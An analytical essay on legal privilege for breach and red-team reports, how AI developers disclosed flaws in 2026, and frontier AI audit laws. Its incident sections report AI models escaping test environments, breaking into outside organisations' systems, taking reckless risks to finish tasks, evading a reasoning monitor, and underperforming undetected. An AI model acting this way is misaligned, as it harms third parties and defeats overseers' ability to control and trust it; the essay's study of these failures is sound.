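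The bank already had a standing contract with the security company Mandiant, signed in November 2015, and a work order of January 2019 covered incident response, forensic analysis, help with repairs and a final report. After confirming the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on 20 July 2019. Four days later, all three signed an agreement for Mandiant to provide the same services on the same payment terms, but to work under Debevoise's direction and deliver its results to Debevoise. They added penetration testing on 26 July. The first customer lawsuit followed on 30 July, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

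Mandiant finished its report on 4 September. Debevoise received it first, but copies then went to the bank's legal department, its board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an outside accountant. The bank paid Mandiant first from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense, then from its cybersecurity budget. In December it relabelled the cybersecurity payments as legal expenses.

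When customers demanded the report, Capital One claimed work-product protection. In May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered the bank to produce it, and a month later the district judge upheld the order over the bank's objection. The court applied a two-part test. It asked first whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, which nobody disputed, and second whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation.

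Capital One lost on the second part. It argued that an investigation for business purposes would have been very different and would have focused on repairs. But the old and new contracts described identical services. The bank had the burden of proof, and it offered too little evidence that the lawyers had changed the substance of the work. In the court's view, Capital One had arranged to receive through Debevoise what it had already contracted to receive directly from Mandiant.

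The wide distribution also hurt the bank's case. The magistrate treated it as a sign that the bank had needed the report for business and regulatory reasons, and the district judge agreed. Sharing the report did not necessarily waive the protection, according to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*, a law firm's account of the magistrate's order, and the district judge never had to decide whether it had. He ordered the bank to give the report to the plaintiffs under the case's protective order, so the ruling did not by itself make the report public.

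Capital One had warned that such a ruling would push companies to give up their on-call investigators or to hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. The court replied that companies could use separate vendors, contracts or teams. It did not discuss the option of having no report at all.

### Reports that nobody wrote

Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they routinely told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that about three-quarters of investigations ended in a written report before the Capital One case, and at most a quarter did afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would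 have to "document all the screw ups".

The worst failures were the least likely to be recorded in writing. Several lawyers were happy to order a report when the company's defences had been good or a lawsuit seemed unlikely, but avoided one when the findings were bad. The surviving reports therefore make corporate security look better than it was. Investigators also said that technical staff found it harder to get money for repairs without a written recommendation, and that spoken advice was lost when employees left.

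Lawyers also shaped the reports that investigators did write. One told them to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable.

Outsiders learned even less. Insurers almost never received a forensic report, although they paid many of the bills and might have used the information to set better security requirements. Some lawyers showed them slides but wouldn't let them keep copies or take photographs. Regulators' success in getting information depended on their power. A state insurance regulator could usually compel insurers to talk by threatening their licences. Another regulator seldom obtained a report but often didn't need one to establish a violation.

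These interviews are good evidence that the practice exists, but weaker evidence of how common it is. The researchers chose specialists and took their recommendations for further interviewees, so the sample isn't random. They didn't interview companies' own general counsels, who might have given different reasons for avoiding reports. They relied on written notes because recording would have made participants uncomfortable. They did send everyone interviewed a summary of the findings, and made minor corrections.

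Schwarcz and colleagues found little evidence that fear of disclosure had much effect on testing before a breach, the part of their study most relevant to red teaming. Most participants thought the benefit of finding weaknesses far outweighed the risk of a damaging document, although some lawyers worried that clients would test less or speak less frankly. The fear did weaken the wording of reports. Lawyers removed dramatic language and red warning labels, and one told a testing company to leave a terrible assessment in draft.

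The researchers therefore proposed a new privilege for investigations after a breach, which companies would keep even if they shared the results. They paired it with a duty to disclose specific evidence, so that the privilege would not simply protect careless companies. They deliberately excluded testing before a breach from the privilege. Some states, by contrast, protect environmental self-audits by statute.

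Developers of AI models may be more cautious about testing than the companies in the study. One lawyer thought a security assessment was very unlikely to identify the specific weakness that later caused a breach. But when a red team finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the finding describes the harm itself, so it is more likely to match a later lawsuit. Developers still have strong reasons to test, because they want a product that works and may have promised customers or governments to look for flaws.

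### Three red-team reports

Suppose first that engineers test a model before release and write up the flaws for the product team. No lawyer needs the report to give advice, and the company would have run the test regardless of any lawsuit. The report is an ordinary business record, like Premera's audits, and copying a lawyer into the email would not make it privileged.

A report commissioned by outside counsel has a better chance of being protected. Eichen and colleagues think privilege would probably apply if counsel directed the testing in order to advise on compliance with particular laws, though no court had ruled on the question when they wrote. Their examples include testing a hiring tool for bias so that lawyers can advise on discrimination law. It is harder to claim privilege for a general search for jailbreaks. A developer whose published safety policy promises adversarial testing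 before each release can't easily claim that it ran the test mainly for legal advice. Work-product protection is even less likely, because a lawsuit over a model that has harmed nobody is usually speculative. A developer that already faces similar suits could argue that it expects more, but it would then have difficulty meeting the second part of the Capital One test.

The third report is one the developer shares with an outside evaluator. If the report was privileged, sharing it probably forfeits the privilege unless the two have a common legal interest, and an evaluator valued for its independence would have difficulty claiming one. Work-product protection could survive if the evaluator is not an opponent and keeps the document confidential. The evaluator's own report is unlikely to have either protection, because it is written to assess the developer rather than to help a lawyer. A confidentiality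 agreement does not override a court order to disclose the report. Charnock and colleagues list legal risk among developers' worries about embedded assessments, and recommend that developers and evaluators agree in advance how to handle legally required disclosure.

That risk probably explains why Anthropic keeps privileged material from METR's embedded team. The exception is reasonable for a lawyer's advice, but it could become a large gap in assessors' access. If a developer had lawyers direct its most worrying tests, it could withhold the results from assessors without breaking its promise of employee-like access.

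Eichen and colleagues recommend something similar in their guide, written while the 2023 executive order was still in force. They advise companies to run two tracks, one for ordinary testing and one under lawyers to identify legal risks. Ideally, each track would have its own team and, where outsiders do the work, its own vendor. They also advise letting as few people as possible see the legal results. They consider it safest to give regulators and the public nothing from the legal track, or only a minimal summary, because even a partial disclosure could let an opponent in a lawsuit obtain the related documents.

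Their model for the two tracks is the retailer Target, which kept one of two investigations into its 2013 breach privileged. Target's case may be unusual. Payment card companies had required it to have an independent investigation, so the second track had little to do with privilege. The vast majority of lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed also said that companies did not commonly run two investigations after a breach.

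More seriously, the advice may keep the people who can fix a model from learning enough about what is wrong with it. In breach investigations, lawyers kept strategic discussions to a small group, and some asked the staff who knew the systems best to leave calls once they had supplied the facts. Investigators compared passing recommendations to clients through lawyers to a game of telephone. A jailbreak is at least as hard to pass on this way, because engineers need the exact prompts to reproduce it and check a repair. Once the engineers know about the flaw, the other side can question them about it under oath.

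The two-track plan makes sense for questions that need a lawyer, such as whether a model's output infringes copyright. For most safety flaws, a developer would give up a lot of useful communication for legal protection that a court may refuse.

### What courts have ordered OpenAI to produce

In the consolidated copyright litigation in New York, OpenAI claimed privilege over a spreadsheet of prompts and the model's replies. Its employees and lawyers had generated the prompts after in-house counsel told them to work together on copyright compliance. This was close to the counsel-led testing that Eichen and colleagues recommend, but it lacked most of the precautions they describe. On 1 October 2025, the court ruled that the spreadsheet was a business document (Favro, *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*). Nobody had marked it privileged or even confidential,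 and it contained no comments from counsel. Two entries suggesting that someone should contact a lawyer were not enough to make it privileged.

OpenAI also withheld internal messages about model training, technical risks and safety. The court ordered it to produce most of the disputed material. In some messages, employees considered ignoring legal advice but didn't say what the advice was, so the messages revealed no privileged communication. OpenAI had set up one Slack channel at its general counsel's direction to discuss legal questions, but the court judged the messages there one by one. It let OpenAI withhold several passages that recorded legal advice. Favro concludes that technical safety questions can be privileged if the document shows a lawyer advising on them.

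These were copyright suits, and the spreadsheet recorded tests for copyright compliance, but a red team's log of jailbreaks also consists largely of prompts and replies. A plaintiff in an injury case could cite the ruling to argue that such a log is an ordinary technical record, though one trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

Plaintiffs may also find failures that the developer never recorded. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, but the judges decided that the others were relevant too because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with those works. In a sample of that size, a failure that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear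 about 200 times. If injury plaintiffs obtained similar samples, they could measure the failure rate themselves, so a developer would gain less by not testing. However, the logs would not show that the developer had known about the failures before the lawsuit.

Plaintiffs in one case can also obtain evidence from another. Weld (2026), in *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*, reports that OpenAI had to give the copyright plaintiffs testimony that three executives gave in Elon Musk's separate suit over the company's conversion into a for-profit. A test report that one plaintiff obtains may therefore reach others whose claims the developer did not anticipate when writing it.

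Victims of the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, their families and the government of British Columbia have sued OpenAI for negligence over the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California refused to keep those conversations sealed, according to Head Topics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case*. She allowed narrow redactions of tactical advice and instructions for making weapons. These are a user's logs rather than test records, but plaintiffs in a negligence case would naturally ask next what the company's own tests had shown about similar conversations.

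A developer in that position may want to answer the question, because thorough red teaming is good evidence of care, but it would then have trouble keeping the rest of the record private. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI denied infringing wilfully but claimed privilege over its reasons for deleting two datasets believed to contain pirated books. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that it could not do both, according to Legal Reader's *OpenAI Ordered to Share Documents in Copyright Lawsuit*. OpenAI had put its state of mind at issue by relying on its good faith, and had kept changing its position on whether the reasons were privileged. A district judge can overturn the order, but the principle behind it is well established. A developer that tells a jury about the flaws its red team found and fixed should therefore expect to hand over the reports on flaws it did not fix.

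## When developers disclose flaws, and why

A court can order a developer to hand over its records only after somebody has sued. Before that, unless a law requires a report, the developer decides whom to tell about a flaw, and when. Disclosure can help or hurt the developer, depending on what its rivals have said and whether anyone harmed by the flaw already knows about it.

| At stake | In general | If rivals stay silent | If a victim already knows |
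|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain:** trust | People believe its later reports more readily | May fall at first, since only this developer seems to have the problem | Small, because the disclosure looks forced |
| **Gain:** credit for candour | Praise, and perhaps a better hearing from officials | Largest | Little, unless it adds facts the victim lacks |
| **Gain:** warning others | Others can look for the same flaw | Largest, since nobody else will warn them | Smaller, if the victim has published details |
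| **Gain:** getting ahead of a leak | It gives its own account first | Depends on how many people know | Urgent until the victim identifies the developer, then too late |
| **Loss:** customers | Some may leave | They can move to rivals that look safer | Some leave whether or not it speaks |
| **Loss:** regulators' attention | Questions and demands for records | Falls on one company | Comes anyway |
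| **Loss:** help to attackers | Details may help them repeat the attack | Greater, if rivals have the same unrepaired flaw | Smaller for facts already in public |
| **Loss:** delay of a release | Outsiders may expect a pause for repairs | Rivals gain ground | It must pause or explain itself anyway |

When rivals stay silent, a disclosure is more useful to the public and does more harm to the company that makes it. The company may still disclose if the flaw is likely to leak. Suppose a developer would suffer three times as much harm if someone else exposed the flaw as it would from disclosing first. If it cares only about limiting that harm, it does better to stay silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. Each additional person who knows about the flaw raises that chance, and a victim who knows can make exposure almost certain.

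Anthropic announced on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems, and by 10 August members of Congress had sent it a list of questions. In September, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. He also asked whether it would hold back training runs, as OpenAI had. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta after a similar admission and called for federal disclosure obligations. Both companies would have avoided these letters, at least for a while, if they had kept quiet.

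The delay caused by disclosure is harder to estimate. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks and that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. But a developer that took the same flaws equally seriously in private would have lost the same time, so disclosure causes only the extra delay that the company would otherwise have skipped. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers either company lost.

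### The incidents of 2026

In the Hugging Face case, the models got out of OpenAI's own test environment. Several other incidents happened at Irregular, an Israeli company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, where machines that should have been offline mistakenly had internet access. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has confirmed that the breaches at its four clients were all part of the same issue. All dates below are in 2026.

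| Case | Event | Developer knew | Told victim or government | Public learned | What came before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face reported an unknown attacker on 16 July |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one could not be reached | 30 July | OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records |
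| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August or later | Before publication | By 19 September | Anthropic found more records while preparing them for METR |
| OpenAI at Irregular | May | Late July | By 4 August | 4 August | Irregular told OpenAI, and Anthropic had gone public |
| Meta, one company | May | Late July | Unclear | 5 August | A leak to The Information |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | Companies and authorities, dates unclear | 18 September | A report in The Wall Street Journal |

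The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report, and those for the three organisations come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Constantin dates the incidents at Irregular as a group to May, but that can't be right for all of them because Anthropic's began in April. EDRM (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement of its Irregular case to 4 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, while Fortune (2026) dates the first press report to 6 August. The dates for Google come from The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

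Irregular told the other developers in "late July", probably between the 27th and the 31st. Anthropic notified Irregular of the fault on 27 July and says that neither company had known about it until Anthropic's review the week before. The delays below assume the 27–31 July range.

| Case | From event to developer's knowledge | From knowledge to victim | From knowledge to public |
|---|---|---|---|
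| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 7–9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Anthropic, three organisations | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth case | At least 6 months | Unclear | At most 7 weeks |
| OpenAI at Irregular | 8–13 weeks | At most 8 days | 4–8 days |
| Meta | 8–13 weeks | Unclear | 5–9 days |
| Google | 8–13 weeks | Unclear | 49–53 days |

Most of the wait, or at least half of it in Google's case, came before the developer knew that anything had happened. Most of the victims would have heard sooner with better monitoring than with any disclosure rule.

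OpenAI's one-day delay also depends on when it is considered to have known of the problem. By 20 July it had linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, but around 26 May an internal team had already seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were misusing an internal service, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI reported the software flaw to the vendor on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face's systems peaked within a week. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

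Independent reviewers could not determine when OpenAI should have known there was a problem. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. That period excluded the missed warnings of May and June, which the public knows about mainly from OpenAI.

### What made each developer speak

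OpenAI had little choice but to disclose that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement five days before OpenAI disclosed its role. When OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the investigators or the police might have followed up that lead.

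OpenAI (2026) said it published its preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened. That may well be true, but a victim was already investigating, so we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have published for that reason alone.

The victim also affected how much OpenAI had to disclose. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more detail. Five days later, Hugging Face published an in-depth technical report. Forlini (2026) contrasted it with OpenAI's short update in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, but still left out the instructions that staff had given the agents.

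The cases at Irregular allow a fairer comparison, because four developers learned of the same fault within about a week. Anthropic disclosed first. The two victims it had managed to reach had noticed nothing, and no leak is known to have forced it to disclose, although several organisations knew by then. OpenAI followed five days later. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Meta confirmed its case only after people familiar with it had spoken to a reporter. Meta had known for nine days at most, so it may have been preparing an announcement, whereas Google had known for about seven weeks.

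Google said the incidents didn't require public disclosure because its model had done no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google considered its safety checks to have worked, since the model stopped each time. The affected companies knew about the incidents, so public disclosure would mainly have helped others. It would have warned other developers and their customers, and outsiders could have asked for evidence that the model stopped when Google says it did. Anthropic faced a similar choice over one of its three incidents, in which the model also stopped once it identified the target as real, and it published that incident with the other two.

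Severity doesn't explain who kept quiet, because Meta's model reportedly changed the other company's internal systems. Rivals' behaviour might explain some of it. By 5 August three competitors had made similar admissions, so Google risked less embarrassment by speaking but also had less credit to gain. A company in that position may reasonably expect the story to fade if it says nothing. Four companies are too few to test this, and they differ in other ways.

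Irregular knew about all four cases. On 7 August, six weeks before Google's case came out, Mercer (2026) reported in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* that the company had refused to say whether there were others. Irregular later published its own account, but a critic told The Record that nothing in it was "falsifiable by an outside reader". A testing company that depends on developers for business has good reason to let them make their own announcements. As a result, the public couldn't tell whether the list was complete.

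AISI found an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5 and, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reported it on 4 August. A developer has much less choice about disclosing a flaw when the tester is free to publish.

Disclosure was most useful as a warning. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to start searching its records two days later. Anthropic found the fault and told Irregular, which told the other developers. Only the first step required a public statement, because Anthropic had no private channel through which it would have learned that it should look. The later warnings were passed on privately by companies that worked together.

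Disclosing quickly can make a report less accurate. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with its models' behaviour, mostly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It also listed several differences between its case and OpenAI's, nearly all of them flattering to Anthropic. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew the claim about what its models believed. It now thinks they interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and took reckless risks to finish the task. It attributes the earlier mistake to a preliminary analysis done quickly to allow timely disclosure. Six days was still a reasonable deadline, given that Anthropic later corrected the record, but a first report should cover only dates and events, and a later one should explain the causes.

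### Flaws with no outside victim

All six cases involved somebody outside the company who could complain or talk to a journalist. Ordinary red-team findings involve no such person, so the six cases are very weak evidence of how often developers disclose what their own tests find. Undisclosed flaws are also missing from the public record, which would look the same whether there were six such incidents in 2026 or 60, with 54 kept secret.

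A few examples suggest that flaws known only to the developer become public more slowly. OpenAI staff first publicly described the agents' activity in May, before any attack on Hugging Face, at a security conference on 5 August. An internal team had noticed some of it about ten weeks earlier. The staff might never have mentioned it without the later attack.

Anthropic provides the other example. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's protections against biological weapons that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on 14 August, three and a half to four and a half months after the gap closed, in the fourth section of a routine risk report. Most of the press coverage focused on another part of the report. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a failure that outsiders could hardly have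 found, but it took far longer to disclose this failure than the six days it took to disclose the break-ins.

Developers also set their own thresholds for disclosure. On 28 July OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. But it said it was finding a small number of lesser cases in which models had used other people's exposed login details, and that it would notify the owners of those services directly. Direct notice is a sensible way to protect the owners, but it leaves the public knowing only that the number of cases is small. Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside the limits set for it. By his account, Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

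Searches of the complete records would be a better guide than counts of announcements. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found six that broke into outside systems, or about one in 23,500. It then found that it had missed a set of runs, one of which contained the fourth incident. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity. However, Anthropic was still searching its own files with its own model. METR's investigation should provide a check, because its agreement gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it.

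### What system cards include

Private findings that become public usually do so through the developer's system card, and no victim or journalist influences what goes into it. Developers do include some bad news. OpenAI's September 2026 system card disclosed Astra's ability to underperform undetected, which a company that wanted only to advertise would have left out.

Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for the results of its internal prompt injection tests and its counts of how often Astra reasons about being graded, because they don't have the same attacks or the company's logs. Gray Swan's figure for Astra is much easier to check, since it doesn't depend on OpenAI's word alone.

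An accurate summary can also leave out a lot. For example, the sentence about critical-severity jailbreaks in the Claude Opus 5.5 card includes no count of the less serious ones.

The break-ins were a harder test of the earlier system cards, because they showed what the models did outside the developer's tests. Anthropic says the cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, but nothing as serious. It had no warning from its checks before release. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

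When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying simulation results to the real world, but an 80% rate is hard to reconcile with a card that describes only mild versions of the problem.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic had concealed the result, since it had not yet run the test. But readers of a card usually can't tell whether the developer looked for a danger and didn't find it, or never looked. A list of what the developer left untested would help, and it would cost far less than most of the testing. Anthropic can list only the gaps it knows about, and it expects others remain.

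Publishing raw evidence lets outsiders disagree with the developer. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can judge whether the model knew it was on the real internet. It initially held back the other transcripts to protect the organisations affected. In July it claimed that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened, but Casar said nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs. The later assessment supports the claim for the classifiers that screen for hacking, which would have stopped all three incidents first disclosed. A separate set, for models working autonomously, would have stopped two of the three. One new monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated.

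*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an independent assessment from the nonprofit SaferAI, helps explain why omissions are hard to identify. It scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, the median was 18%, and the lowest score was 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

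The study covers what companies promise, while a system card reports what a company did for one model. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice and that their scoring involves judgement. A developer with a vague policy could still publish an excellent card. But in many of the policies, the company says only that it "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate", so if its card leaves that step out, nobody can show that it broke a commitment. Most of the companies also scored close to zero for commitments to search for previously unknown risks, which open-ended red teaming is supposed to find.

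## What audit laws require of frontier developers

Most measures that people call audit laws don't require developers to search for flaws that nobody has listed. "Mandatory audit" can mean that a developer must test its model, let outsiders test it, have somebody check its compliance with stated rules, or report what it finds and what goes wrong. As of December 2026, the European Union requires adversarial testing but no compliance audit. Illinois will require a compliance audit from 2028 but no adversarial testing, and California and New York require neither.

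| Measure | Test the model | Let outsiders test it | Have compliance audited | Report results or incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Only as the developer's own policy promises | Only as the policy promises | Every year from 2028 | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Only as the policy promises | Only as the policy promises | No | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Only as the policy promises | Only as the policy promises | No | Yes |
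| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No, but they regulate auditors | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial tests | Yes for companies that follow the code of practice, with exceptions | No | Yes |
| US FRONTIER Act (a bill) | As the policy promises, subject to federal minimum rules | The largest developers must open their systems to licensed verifiers | Every year | Yes |
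| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Voluntary | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | Voluntary | Voluntary | No |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

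The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit requirement to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escapes control. The audit therefore doesn't cover harms such as a chatbot encouraging one user to hurt himself or a hiring tool showing racial bias.

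From 2028 each large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include assessing dangerous capabilities, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased models from theft and managing risks from the company's own use of its models. The act doesn't mention red teaming or set a minimum for the number of attempts, the testers' skill or the time they get.

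Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the work, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or hiring people with expertise in frontier model safety. The state does not license auditors or require developers to switch auditors. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that sells advice to the developer could also audit it.

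The Illinois act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the developer's systems. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but the developer could reply that neither counts as "materials".

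The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may cut whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns permit. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version. The act gives the auditor no right to publish independently or to dispute a cut, so METR's voluntary agreement with Anthropic is stronger on this point.

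The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to get the audit and failing to follow the framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. That description is accurate, but the developer decides what its processes are intended to do.

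### A developer that tests weakly

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before each release, staff will test the model's safeguards against biological weapons misuse and an outside firm will assess them. Staff spend an afternoon making 30 attempts to get past the safeguards, and none succeeds. The outside firm gets two days with ordinary customer access and also finds nothing. The developer then releases the model, although 30 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of almost 10% per attempt, even if the attempts are independent and the grading is perfect.

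An auditor under the Illinois act would first check that the framework covers the ten required subjects, then look for records that both tests were done on the released version before the release date. If the records show this, the auditor would probably conclude that the developer substantially complied and did not materially deviate from its promises. The auditor has no basis in the act for failing the developer on the ground that 30 attempts were too few.

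The auditor could still criticise the developer in three ways. First, the report must assess internal controls in detail, so the auditor could point out that nobody senior had the authority to reject an inadequate test. Second, the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit covers this prohibition. If the developer told the public that it had tested the safeguards "extensively", the auditor could report a violation, although the developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Third, the act lists what a report must contain but does not forbid additions, so the auditor could add that the tests were weak. The developer would have to publish that remark unless it could justify a redaction, but it would not have to run a better test.

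If the developer had instead promised in its framework at least 3,000 attempts by specialists, thirty attempts by ordinary staff would clearly break that promise, and the developer could face a penalty. Two companies could run the same weak test and get opposite conclusions because one had made a more precise promise. A developer can also lower its promise beforehand. It has to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. The "may consider" wording that Stelling and colleagues found in many safety policies would give an auditor even less to enforce.

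### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, impose much the same publication duties as Illinois's law. Neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, reporting and developers' disclosure statements, but none on audits.

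Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also disclose whether outside evaluators took part, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Large developers must also report their assessments of risks from internal use to the state's emergency services office.

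California began to regulate AI auditors on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) list the bills as chapters 179 and 178 of that year's laws. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

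An analysis of SB 813 for the California Assembly, written before the bill became law, distinguishes audits that check compliance with state law from audits that assess a model against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind could catch the developer in the example above if the standard specified how hard testers have to try. However, SB 813 does not require developers to commission either kind.

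The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) describes minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. The bill's rules for auditors changed during its passage, so earlier versions are only a rough guide. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-generated summary of the March 2026 text, lists bans on conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure of information. A disclosure ban protects trade secrets, but it could also stop an auditor from warning the public about a flaw unless the client agrees or another law requires publication.

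A register of auditors is useful even before any law requires audits, because a later law can refer to it instead of setting its own test of competence. But the register does not require any company to be audited. Neither does Executive Order N-9-26, since a governor's order mainly directs state agencies.

### The European duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to red-team a frontier model. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce those risks. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August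 2026.

Article 55 requires methods that reflect the state of the art, so the Commission could object to the 30 attempts in the example even if the developer had promised no more than that. But the article doesn't define the state of the art, require outside testers or provide for an annual audit.

Appendix 3.5 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model in addition to the company's own testing, with two exceptions. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

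One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model whose risks the company has already assessed and accepted. To use the exception, the company must compare the two models on benchmarks and have no reason to think the new one is more dangerous. This is sensible for a small update. A new flagship model should rarely qualify, since it is usually released for its greater capabilities, but the company makes the comparison itself.

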